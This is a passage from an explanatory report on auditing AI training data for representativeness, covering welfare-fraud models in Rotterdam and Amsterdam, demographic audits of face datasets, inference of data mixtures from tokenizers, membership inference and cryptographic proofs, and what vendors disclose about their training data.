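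The auditor also has to check where the outcomes in the data came from. If the tool learned to predict which employees their managers rated highly, it learned the managers' preferences, regardless of the mix of ages in the data. Finally, the auditor tests whether the gaps in the data affect the tool's performance.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

In 2017 the Dutch city of Rotterdam began using a model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture helped build it. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person and combined 500 decision trees (branching sets of yes-or-no questions) into a risk score between 0 and 1. Each year the city investigated the people with the highest scores, on average 1,000 of them. Investigators visited some of them at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes.

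Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries for material on systems like this. Rotterdam was the only city to hand over its model, after a year of negotiation. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, but sent a web page with charts of each variable. The journalists found the individual records behind the charts in the page's source code.

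The records contained no names, telephone numbers or postcodes. After consulting privacy experts and lawyers, Lighthouse Reports decided to keep the records for the analysis and delete them after publication. The city confirmed that it had released them by mistake. According to The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023), the public had to wait six years from the system's launch for a full picture of how it worked.

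The data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, according to *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED that the Pulitzer Center republished. The city had chosen some of them at random, some after anonymous tips, and others in checks on a whole category, such as all the men in one postcode. It declined to say which people it had chosen in which way.

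That information matters because the share of people who had broken a rule varied with how they were selected. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of those the city had picked at random. If women had mostly entered the data through tips and men through random checks, the model would have learned that women were riskier even if both broke the rules equally often.

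The training data included only 52 people under 27. That age group made up 6.93% of the city's welfare recipients, so a proportional dataset would have included about 880 of them. Age was also the most important variable in the model, nearly three times as important as the next. With 52 people, even a simple estimate of how often young recipients broke the rules would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

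The journalists concluded that the model gave young people high risk scores because its training data included too few of them to be useful. That is probably only part of the explanation. In the journalists' own tests, risk scores kept falling with each ten-year increase in age, and the training data had many more records of older people. The small sample makes the scores for young people unreliable, but it doesn't explain why a 50-year-old scored lower than a 40-year-old.

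To measure the effect of each trait, the journalists made copies of the data that differed only in that trait, much like the paired tests of CVs. The model flagged 1.25 times as many people when everyone's sex was set to female as when it was set to male. It flagged about 2.2 times as many when everyone's Dutch was set to poor as when it was set to good. Language was the closest stand-in for ethnicity among the variables. Parents were also more likely to have high scores, but changing only whether someone had a child made much less difference, so most of that gap came from other traits that parents tended to share.

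Some of the inputs would have been poor with any mix of people in the data. Fifty-four were caseworkers' subjective judgments. For a certain field, the model recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so the comment "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as a comment saying the opposite. The outcome labels did not distinguish deliberate fraud from an honest mistake on a form.

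The city's own evaluation found the model 50% better than picking people at random. If random checks find a broken rule 21% of the time, checks based on the model would find one about 32% of the time, and roughly two in three people it selected would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing".

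The leaked records didn't include the outcomes of the investigations, and the city refused to provide them. So Lighthouse Reports could show that the model flagged some groups more often, but not whether it was wrong about them more often. The model also changed every year, and the journalists tested only the version from 2020 and 2021.

Rotterdam accepted the main findings and said it had reached similar conclusions from its own tests. It agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. The city had changed the model's variables four times before suspending it in 2021. *Gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 report by the city's own auditors, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had already found that using low literacy as an input could bias the results and that the city had too few safeguards. The city accepted all six of the report's recommendations.

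The city has since abandoned work on a replacement because it couldn't rule out bias linked to nationality or origin, according to Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*. The same entry states that the old model did not process age. The model file and the city's internal evaluation, both of which the journalists had, contradict this and are much better evidence than a public description, which is all outsiders would have had without the file.

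### Counting faces

Auditors of face datasets often have to work out each person's group from a photograph. Before testing commercial products, Buolamwini and Gebru did this for two collections used to test face software. One of the researchers assigned a skin type to one photograph of each person.

| Dataset | People | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
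| IJB-A | 500 | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Adience | 2,194 | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |

The US government designed IJB-A to be geographically diverse, yet it contained only about 22 darker-skinned women. A product that got a third of them wrong would add 1.5 percentage points to its overall error rate, so its developer could easily miss the problem. But these were test collections, so they don't show what Microsoft, IBM or Face++ used for training.

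One response was to build balanced datasets. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, collected 108,501 images with the aim of balancing seven racial groups.

Labelling that many faces by hand is expensive. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes propose labelling 100 to 1,000 photographs, training a neural network on them to estimate the skin types of the rest, and using existing software to estimate age and sex. They tried this on 10,000 computer-generated faces and on 1,500 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures. Three people labelled all the images by hand for skin type and sex so the researchers could check the results.

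The method checks the data for parity and equal representation. Parity means that a group's share of the data matches its expected share, which was half for each sex and, for age and skin type, the group's estimated share of the world population. Equal representation means that, for example, men and women have the same mix of skin types. The researchers checked each property with three statistical tests and used the majority result. The chi-squared test compares counts, the second test compares averages, and the third uses the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions.

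The network guessed skin type correctly for 76% of the generated faces and at most 65% of the CelebA faces. To allow for these errors, the parity test replaces some guesses with random draws from the expected distribution. If the network is wrong 24% of the time, the test replaces 24% of the guesses. The equal-representation test swaps some people between the groups and replaces some guesses with hand labels. The researchers repeat the process and take the median result.

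| Test | Generated faces | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 4 false alarms in 75 tests | 2 false alarms in 15 tests |
| Equal representation | 11 false alarms in 70 tests | 3 false alarms and 3 missed differences in 56 tests |

The corrections make the method lenient. They changed 88 of 126 verdicts on equal representation, and 84 of those changes made the verdict more tolerant. Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that too many false alarms might discourage people from using the tool, which they hope will help companies comply with the EU's rules on training data. A company checking its own data might welcome a lenient test, but an auditor looking for missing groups should worry more about differences the test misses than about false alarms.

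An auditor may not need a neural network to estimate one group's share of a dataset. If 5% of the faces belong to the group, labelling 500 random photographs by hand would usually give an answer within 2 percentage points. Labels guessed by a network are more useful for combinations of traits, where a small sample contains too few people, but the network then has to be accurate for those combinations.

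CelebA also shows why the choice of population matters. It failed the parity test for most age groups when the researchers compared it with the world population, but celebrities would not be expected to match that population in age. The comparison between men and women is more informative. According to the audit, 73% of the women were in their twenties, compared with 36% of the men, so a model trained on these pictures would have relatively few examples of older women.

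### Data from the whole web

Language models learn from far more text than anyone could label by hand, so auditors usually examine where it came from. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced the origins of 3,916 public datasets of text, speech and video. These covered 608 languages and came from 659 organisations in 67 countries (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*).

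| Creators' location | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America and Europe | 93% of tokens | 61% of hours | 60% of hours |
| Africa and South America | Under 0.2% | Under 0.2% | Under 0.2% |
| Gini coefficient by country | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality, and is 0 if every country contributes equally and close to 1 if one country contributes nearly everything. The number of countries and languages rose every year, but the coefficients had mostly not changed significantly since 2013. Only the spread of language families in text had clearly improved.

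Adding a language to a dataset can raise its Gini coefficient, which indicates greater inequality, even though the dataset now covers more languages. If a dataset is half English and half Spanish, its coefficient is 0. Adding a little Kiswahili, so that the shares become 49%, 49% and 2%, raises it to 0.31. If the calculation had included Kiswahili from the start, with a share of zero, the coefficient would have fallen slightly, from 0.33 to 0.31. Perfect equality would also require as much Icelandic as Mandarin, even though Mandarin has far more speakers.

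The table shows where the creators had their headquarters, not who wrote or spoke the words, so a Kiswahili dataset from a Paris laboratory would count as French. The text datasets were for post-training, when a model learns tasks such as following instructions. The audit did not cover the huge collections of web pages used earlier in training. Longpre and colleagues also couldn't measure how often developers used each dataset or whether private data filled the gaps.

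Image-caption datasets show a similar concentration. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) assigned material in five such datasets to countries. Europe, North America and Oceania, which have about a sixth of the world's people, accounted for 61% to 77% of the material that the researchers could place. The United States had the largest share in four of the datasets (14% to 21%), and Iceland, with only about 400,000 people, had the largest in the fifth (10%). Tourists' photographs might be one reason. If so, an audit that counts places would reveal little about whose faces or lives the data shows.

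The raw web pages are also uneven. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work on C4, a filtered collection of web pages. The English version leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news. The multilingual version covers 101 languages, but many have little text, and the text in smaller languages is much noisier. The number of languages therefore overstates how much a model can learn about some of them.

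It's difficult to say what a general-purpose model's training data should match. The web can't serve as the standard because it changes constantly and, as *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) puts it, "is not an enumerable population". Researchers often use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a substitute. But *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media, and that developers usually train on filtered versions of it.

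An auditor could reasonably judge whether training data is representative by comparing it with the world's population, the model's current users or the people affected by its answers, and each comparison would lead to a different verdict. A patient in Lima, for example, may never use the model but have a doctor who does. It's also unclear whether to count people, documents or words, since one prolific blogger may have written more than a whole village. An auditor can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing one use, such as answering Kenyan patients' questions in Kiswahili, and checking whether the data covers the language, the local diseases and the medicines sold in Kenya.

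### What representative data would prove

No one can tell whether a model is fair or biased just from how representative its training data is. The same data can produce models that behave differently, depending on the inputs the developer uses, the errors it trains the model to avoid and the cut-off it chooses. More varied data often does help, as it did for the multiple sclerosis tool and, by IBM's and Microsoft's own accounts, for their face software.

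Balanced data can also lead to unequal errors. Suppose a hiring tool learns from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each group are good workers. It relies on unbroken employment, which is a worse guide for women because more of them have taken time off to care for children. The tool might recognise 450 of the 500 good workers among the men but only 350 of the 500 among the women. Adding records of another 10,000 women with the same career patterns wouldn't solve this, but using a better input might.

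Balancing a dataset also leaves biased outcomes in place. Suppose a city investigates 1,000 men and 1,000 women on welfare, and 200 of each have broken a rule. Inspectors search the women's homes more thoroughly and find 180 of the 200 violations, but only 120 of the men's. The dataset has equal numbers of men and women, yet a model trained on it will rate women as 1.5 times as risky as men. Testing the model against the same records will appear to confirm this, because the undetected violations are missing from those records too.

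Amsterdam tried to correct the data for a model it built to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. The model used 15 inputs, which did not include sex or ethnicity. Lighthouse Reports obtained the following results for the first version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
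| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants and the last is worse for Dutch ones. The city chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then reweighted the training records. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to records of people with Western nationalities and less to those of others. It did the reverse among applications that did not deserve investigation. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data.

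On past applications, the correction almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities. However, it widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else on another measure of wrongful flagging. The city then used the model on real applications for three months in 2023, and the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. The city shelved the model that November.

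The cut-off was probably too low for real applications, which could explain the extra investigations. More than half the training records carried the label "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of recipients. A low cut-off doesn't explain why the bias changed direction. The reweighting may not have caused the reversal, because the pilot used different applicants at a different time. Either way, the pilot shows that a correction that works on past records may not last.

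The labels may also have been part of the problem, since the city admitted that caseworkers' judgments of what deserved investigation were subjective. Reweighting changes how much each judgment counts but can't correct a wrong one.

An auditor who can retrain the model can test whether a shortage of data is causing its errors. For the Leeds tool, the auditor would train versions on the records of 125, 250 and then all 500 older employees, keep everything else the same, and test each version on other older people with reliable outcomes. If the error rate falls from 30% to 24% and then 19%, more records would probably help. If it stays at about 19% throughout, the auditor should look at the inputs and labels instead. The test requires the vendor's code as well as its data, and neither is much use if the outcomes are wrong.

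### When nobody recorded who is who

Many datasets don't record race, disability or other traits an auditor wants to compare. Guessing them can greatly distort the apparent size of a small group. Suppose 500 of 10,000 people belong to a group, and software identifies both members and non-members correctly 95% of the time. It will find 475 of the 500 members but also mislabel 475 of the other 9,500 people. The group will appear to have 950 members, nearly twice its true size.

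If the auditor knows the software's error rates, the correction is

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

which gives (0.095 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.05, the correct answer. The auditor has to measure those error rates on a hand-labelled sample of similar people. The correction repairs the total without revealing which of the 950 people are the real members, so it can't repair a comparison of their outcomes. Software can also be worst at labelling the people an audit is meant to protect, as the errors on darker-skinned women in Gender Shades showed.

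Asking people directly is more accurate, but some will refuse, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Sensitive records can also leak. Rotterdam removed the names from its data but still released information about people's lives that it had meant to keep private. Even without a name, a person may be identifiable if they are the only one in the data with a particular age, language and family situation.

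Lighthouse Reports made synthetic records so that others could check its work without seeing the real ones. The synthetic records mostly gave similar results, but they reversed the gap between men and women. In the real data, women were more likely than men to have high scores, while in the synthetic data men were slightly more likely to.

In Amsterdam, the journalists designed the tests, city staff ran them on applicants' records, and the journalists received only totals for each group. This protected applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's numbers. They saw no sign of tampering, and the results largely agreed with internal reports. However, when the city repeated parts of its own analysis, it couldn't recreate the original split between training and test data or reproduce all its published results. Saving a copy of the data and code at each stage would have let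 the city do both without giving the journalists any applicant's records.

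## Inferring training data without seeing it

Lighthouse Reports obtained Rotterdam's training data only because the city released it by mistake. Auditors without access to the training data have to infer what it contains from something the vendor does release, or persuade the vendor to prove facts about the data without handing it over.

### Reading the tokenizer

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer uses a fixed table to split it into pieces called tokens. Many vendors publish the table even when they keep the model secret, because they charge by the token and customers want to estimate their bills. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2024) shows how to estimate from this table the mix of text used to build it.

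Most developers build the table by byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters (strictly, bytes), counts every adjacent pair in a large body of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats the count and merge tens of thousands of times and records the merges in order. The 52nd merge in the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o joined a semicolon to a line break. That pair is rare in prose but ends many lines of computer code, so the text must have included a lot of code.

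Suppose a developer trained a tokenizer on a mix of English and Spanish text, and only three letter pairs mattered. The invented figures below are each pair's occurrences per 1,000 characters.

| Pair | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 0 |
| e + n | 10 | 20 |
| i + n | 20 | 5 |

The tokenizer's first merge is "th" and its second is "en". If x is the English share of the text, "th" can only have beaten "en" if

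30x ≥ 10x + 20(1 − x), so x ≥ 0.5.

And "en" can only have beaten "in" if

10x + 20(1 − x) ≥ 20x + 5(1 − x), so x ≤ 0.6.

Two merges are enough to place the English share between 50% and 60%. A real tokenizer has thousands of merges, and each gives an inequality for every pair that wasn't chosen. The auditor collects sample text in each language and replays the merges on it to count the pairs at each step. A linear program, a standard method for finding the best values under many such constraints, then solves for the shares. Because the samples aren't the developer's exact text, some inequalities will conflict, so the program finds the shares that violate them least in total.

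Hayase and colleagues tested this on tokenizers they built from known mixtures. With ten languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points. It rose to about 1.7 points when they built the tokenizers from general web pages but took their samples from Wikipedia. The error was about 1.3 points for five kinds of mostly English text, such as books, web pages and code, which share much of their vocabulary.

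They then estimated the mix behind commercial tokenizers of the time.

| Tokenizer | Estimated mix |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.1% English |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% code, 3.2% languages other than English |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% languages other than English |
| Llama 3 (added merges only) | 48.5% languages other than English, 30.2% code |
| Mistral NeMo | 46.6% languages other than English |
| Gemma | 45.7% English, 28.4% other languages |
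| Claude (early versions) | 57.5% code, 38.8% English, 3.7% other languages |

The estimate for GPT-4o includes 2.0% Dutch and 1.4% Hindi, although Hindi has about twenty times as many speakers. These are shares of bytes, and a Hindi character takes three bytes while a Dutch letter usually takes one, so the gap in characters is even wider.

All these figures describe the tokenizer's data, and the developer may have trained the model on something else. Meta reported that 82% of the data for its first Llama model came from general web pages and 4.5% from books. Hayase and colleagues estimated 11.3% web and 23.1% books for that model's tokenizer, and suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from different text. The mismatch is clearer for Llama 3. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges in that tokenizer from GPT-3.5's and added 27,744, so most of the merges reflect OpenAI's data. *Membership Inference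 Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) lists five companies as having built tokenizers from their models' own training data, but the list includes the first Llama, which conflicts with what Hayase and colleagues suspect.

Vendors can also withhold the evidence. Anthropic didn't publish the tokenizer for Claude 3. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that a tokenizer can work without its list of merges, so a vendor could publish the tokens and withhold the merges.

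A tokenizer's tokens alone can help show whether a developer used a particular dataset. OpenAI's tokenizers include "davidjl", a distinctive string from a Reddit user's data that is unlikely to have become a token unless it appeared often in the tokenizer's training text. Tong and colleagues' best method reached an AUC of 0.771 at telling which datasets had gone into a tokenizer with 200,000 tokens. In *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) improved on it by concentrating on rare tokens, and found that scrambling the order of merges didn't protect the vendor. But knowing that a developer used a dataset doesn't establish what share of the training data it made up.

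In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of each category in a model's training data from the text the model writes. They gave models neutral prompts, used a classifier to sort the output into categories, and corrected for the classifier's known mistakes. They then measured the overlap between the estimated and actual shares, defined as 1 minus the total variation distance. With six broad categories, the overlap was 94% to 95% for three models and 79% for a fourth. It fell to between 62% and 66% with 17 categories, and to 30% with 87 programming languages.

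A high overlap can hide a large error in a small category. In a later test on OLMo 3, a model with published training data, the overlap was 86%, but the method estimated Wikipedia's share at 8.3% when it was 0.04%, and books at 3.4% when they were 12.6%. The method also assumes that what a model writes still reflects its original training data, but the later training that turns a model into a chatbot can change that.

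### Estimating a group's share

A hospital that buys a medical chatbot may want to know what share of the patients in the chatbot's training data were women. Inferring this from the finished model is called distribution inference, or property inference. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, point out that distribution inference is hard to separate from the ordinary purpose of machine learning, since a model is supposed to learn the statistics of its data. Most researchers treat it as an attack on confidentiality, but *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts* (2022) uses it for auditing.

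Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, tried it on conversations between patients and doctors. Their main method had five steps:

1. Collect conversations similar to those in the target model's training data.
2. Assemble training sets in which the share of female patients is 20%, 30% and so on up to 80%.
3. Train five or six comparison models at each share, starting from the same base model as the target.
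4. Have each comparison model write many conversations, and record how often words such as "his" and "female" appear.
5. Train a second, simpler model to predict the share from the word counts, then give it the target's word counts.

They also tried a much simpler method, in which they had the target model write conversations and counted the female patients. They tested both methods on models for which the true share of female patients was 30%, 50% or 70%. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

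| Base model | Trained on both sides: counting patients | Trained on both sides: word counts | Trained on doctors' replies: counting patients | Trained on doctors' replies: word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| Pythia | 3.8 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 14.5 | 8.8 |

Guessing 50% every time would give an average error of 13.3 points. Both methods did far better when the model had learned to write both sides of the conversation. When it had learned only the doctors' replies, counting patients was worse than guessing 50%. Patients mostly reveal their sex in their own messages, so a model trained only on the replies still writes patients' messages much as the base model does.

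The word-count method also requires the auditor to know the base model, the training method and the size of the dataset, and to have similar data that differs only in the share of women. When the researchers used the wrong base model for the comparison models, the error for models trained on replies rose from about 7 percentage points to 20 at true shares of 30% and 70%, the same error as guessing 50%.

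These assumptions might hold for a small model that a hospital has adapted from a public one, but they fail for the largest commercial models, because nobody outside the company has similar data or could afford to train 35 comparison models of that size. Researchers can also infer training mixtures from a model's weights, but *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) does this for models with 90,000 to 150,000 parameters, while commercial models have billions. *WARP* (2026) recovers the mix of subjects used to adapt an existing model, not the data used to train the original. Later training can also mislead an auditor. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026), later training moved the apparent share of women so far from the true one that counting patients was no better than guessing.

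### Was this record used?

Membership inference is a way to test whether a developer trained a model on a particular record, such as a novelist's chapter or a patient's file. Models tend to assign a higher probability to text they were trained on, so the tests usually look for text that the model predicts unusually well. The auditor must already have the record, and a correct result doesn't show how common such records are in the training data. Luo and colleagues combined the results of many membership tests to estimate the shares of six categories, but the overlap between the estimated and actual shares never exceeded 48%.

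The tests are also unreliable for single records. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) ran LiRA, a leading test, with a large number of comparison models, but LiRA's AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. *CheckMIABench* (2026) used models partway through their first pass over a shuffled collection of text, and compared passages already used in training with passages not yet used. No test had an AUC significantly above chance for models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

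Earlier tests often looked better because the training text and the comparison text differed in other ways. If all the training text dates from before 2023 and all the comparison text from after, a program can separate them by the events they mention, without using the model. CheckMIABench checked that this kind of shortcut didn't work on its data.

Even a test that beats chance can be wrong about most of the documents it flags. Suppose a developer trained on 100 of 10,000 candidate documents, and a test flags 20% of those 100 and 1% of the rest. It will flag 20 documents correctly and 99 incorrectly. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, fell substantially when the models were well trained and training examples made up a realistically small share of the candidates.

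*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to list documents that a model was probably trained on while capping the expected share listed wrongly. With a 10% cap, a list of 50 documents should include, on average, no more than about five that the developer didn't use. But any such guarantee depends on knowing how the test scores unused documents. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that outsiders can't establish this for a large model, because they can't retrain it without the disputed text.

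*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) shows that a positive result can also come from similar text elsewhere in the data, so it can't prove that the developer used a particular record. The tests can also miss text that was paraphrased before training. According to *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026), a developer can make the tests unstable by rewording its training text while keeping the meaning.

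Zhang and colleagues recommend marking data before it is published. An article's owner could pick one of 1,000 random strings, hide it in the page and keep the other 999 private. A model that was not trained on the page would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning the published string a higher probability than all the others. This works only for data that somebody has marked before the developer collects it. For older text, Zhang and colleagues accept a model's ability to reproduce long passages as sound evidence, if the auditor does the extraction properly.

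### Proofs from the vendor

A cooperative vendor can prove some facts about its data while keeping the data secret. It first publishes a commitment, typically a short code calculated from the data. Outsiders can't work back from the code to the data, but altering any record would change the code, so the vendor can't swap the data without being caught. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the vendor did a particular calculation correctly on the committed data, and reveals only the result.

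Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, combined these in a system called ZKAudit. For the Leeds supermarket's screening tool, it would work as follows:

1. The vendor publishes a commitment to each staff record in the training data.
2. It trains the tool, using public random numbers to set the order of the records, and produces a proof for every training step.
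3. It publishes those proofs and a commitment to the finished model.
4. The auditor asks a question, such as what share of the records belong to people aged 55 or over.
5. The vendor answers 5%, and proves that it calculated this from the same records it used for training.

Anyone can check a proof in about a hundredth of a second, but producing one for a single training step on one image took between 48 seconds and 5½ minutes, depending on the precision.

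The researchers tested ZKAudit on MobileNet v2, a small image classifier, and on a small film recommender. Checking a training set of 1,020 pictures, either for copyright or for the shares of demographic groups, cost $108, or about 10 cents a picture. The pictures were of flowers, so the test measured the cost of a demographic audit but not its accuracy. At the same rate, an audit of FairFace's 108,501 faces would cost about $11,500. An audit that retrained the film recommender with changed inputs, to see how its recommendations changed, cost $8,456.

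These proofs are far from practical for large language models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training is much harder to prove than a model's answers because it takes many steps, each dependent on the last. An earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, another image classifier. At that speed, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years to prove. ZKAudit can save work by starting from a public model that is already trained, but the proof then covers only the data used to adapt it.

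*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) handles much larger models and avoids this burden by leaving the training out of the proof. The vendor commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the vendor proves how well the model did on it. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. Because the vendor commits first, it can't tailor the model to the test. The auditor could use the method to measure a gap in performance between two groups, but such a gap is only indirect evidence about the training data, which the vendor never has to commit to.

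Some chips can run a program in a sealed area and use a key built in by the manufacturer to sign a statement of which program ran on which data. An auditor checks the signature and compares the code identifying the data with the vendor's commitment. This takes less computation than ZKAudit because the chip doesn't have to construct a mathematical proof of every step, so it should suit large models much better. However, the auditor has to trust the manufacturer, and Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that their scheme for grading audit evidence assumes nobody has compromised the hardware.

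Ghanem and Al-Bander also warn that a genuine record may cover less than it seems to. They cite a survey of 3,413 web addresses whose researchers excluded 82 because their software might have saved only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the software had stopped at exactly its size limit. A signature on such a file would be valid only for the part the software saved. Similarly, a vendor could provide a valid signature for one data file and leave out three others. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the collection finished, what population it came from, and what was excluded and why.

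### True records of false data

A proof that 5% of the records belong to people aged 55 or over would let the Leeds auditor compare the training data with the supermarket's applicants, 15% of whom are that old. The supermarket would have to supply the 15% figure, because the vendor's data doesn't show where somebody will use the tool. The 5% figure would be accurate only if the recorded ages are. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that ZKAudit doesn't protect against manipulated data, and that the vendor would have to establish separately that its inputs are valid.

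The outcomes in the records can be wrong as well. Rotterdam could have used ZKAudit to prove that its training data included 52 people under 27, and the public wouldn't have needed a leak to find out. But the proof couldn't have shown whether the investigators' findings about those people were right.

Commitments make it easier to check records against outside sources. Once the Leeds vendor has published its commitments, the auditor could choose 100 records at random, have the vendor reveal them in confidence, and compare them with the banks' personnel files. If 5% of the records had false ages, the chance that the sample would include none of them would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Personnel files alone wouldn't show whether the managers' ratings were fair, because they contain the same ratings.

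## What developers disclose about their training data

A cryptographic proof requires a vendor willing to pay to be checked. Most vendors offer at most a written description of their training data, and many offer none. Researchers have counted what vendors publish, mainly for medical devices and general-purpose models, and lawmakers have begun to demand more disclosure.

### Datasheets, model cards and health data

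Timnit Gebru, one of the two researchers behind Gender Shades, proposed "datasheets for datasets" with several colleagues in 2018, borrowing the idea from the datasheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet is a list of questions for a dataset's creators about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and what it is suitable for. One question is whether the dataset identifies groups by age or sex and, if so, how many people are in each.

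Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 to describe finished models. A card gives the model's intended use, its results for different groups, and some information about the data. They expected that developers often couldn't describe their training data in full, and in that case asked for at least a breakdown by relevant factors, such as demographic groups. A model card can therefore include many details about the test data but very few about the training data.

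STANDING Together, an international project on health data, published 29 recommendations in December 2024. Eighteen are for people who document datasets, who should describe who is included, who is missing and why, and how they assigned categories such as ethnicity. The other 11 are for people who use a dataset to build or test a product. They should identify the groups the product might harm in the place where it will be used, and check how well the product works for those groups. A datasheet alone can't provide this information, because the people who write it don't know what others will use the data for.

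All three are voluntary, and a vendor can fill in any of them with nearly meaningless phrases. The invented example below describes a collection of chest X-rays for training a pneumonia detector.

| Question | Entry nobody can check | Checkable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the data from? | Leading European hospitals | All emergency chest X-rays at two named hospitals, in Lyon and Porto, from March 2019 to February 2022 |
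| How old are the patients? | A wide range of ages | 40,000 adults: 9,000 under 40, 15,000 aged 40 to 64, 14,800 aged 65 or over, 1,200 unknown |
| What is their ethnicity? | Diverse | Neither hospital recorded it |
| Who labelled the images? | Medical experts | Two radiologists read each image, and a third settled 2,100 disagreements |
| Who was left out? | Low-quality images | 3,400 patients with blurred images, 2,600 of them aged 65 or over |

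The two hospitals could check the total of about 43,400 by counting their own emergency patients for those three years. The last row shows that excluding blurred images removed 15% of the dataset's older patients but only about 3% of everyone else, perhaps because frail patients find it harder to keep still. Nobody could learn this from the middle column, though it may be true. The entry on ethnicity is also useful, because a buyer can see from it that this dataset can't show whether any ethnic group is missing.

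### Medical devices in Europe

*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) examined the public information on 14 radiology products from 13 vendors. All had the CE mark required for sale in the EU and were in class IIb, a medium-to-high risk class for products that could contribute to serious harm. The researchers asked 55 questions about each product, giving one point for a full answer and half a point for a partial one. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the maximum, with a median of 29.1%.

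The vendors gave at least some description of the inputs and outputs of all 14 products, but much less information about the training data.

| Information about the training data | Products that gave at least some |
|---|---|
| Countries where it was collected | 5 of 14 |
| Number of samples and how they were selected | 5 of 14 |
| Patients' demographic or clinical characteristics | 3 of 14 |
| Period when it was collected | 3 of 14 |
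| How the images were labelled | 3 of 14 |
| Make of scanner | 2 of 14 |
| Nothing at all | 7 of 14 |

The few vendors that described their patients gave doctors useful information. The publications on Transpara, which looks for breast cancer, acknowledged that Western populations were over-represented in its training data and that this might explain its weaker results in an Asian setting. The vendor of Vara, another breast-cancer product, reported that its data might include too few elderly women because it had excluded women without follow-up data. Vara had the highest score of the 14, but its vendor did not warn that nobody had tested it outside Germany.

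Most of the information came from scientific papers. The four products without a paper scored at most 11.8%, while those with one scored at least 22.7%. The EU's public database of medical devices, EUDAMED, listed only four of the products, and none of the entries described how the vendor had developed or tested the device.

Fehr and colleagues looked only at public information, so a vendor with a low score may have given regulators or hospitals much more. One person did the scoring and spent at most ten minutes on each vendor's website. The researchers left out paywalled papers and papers without an author from the vendor. The scores measure whether an answer was publicly available, without assessing whether it was true.

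### Medical devices in the United States

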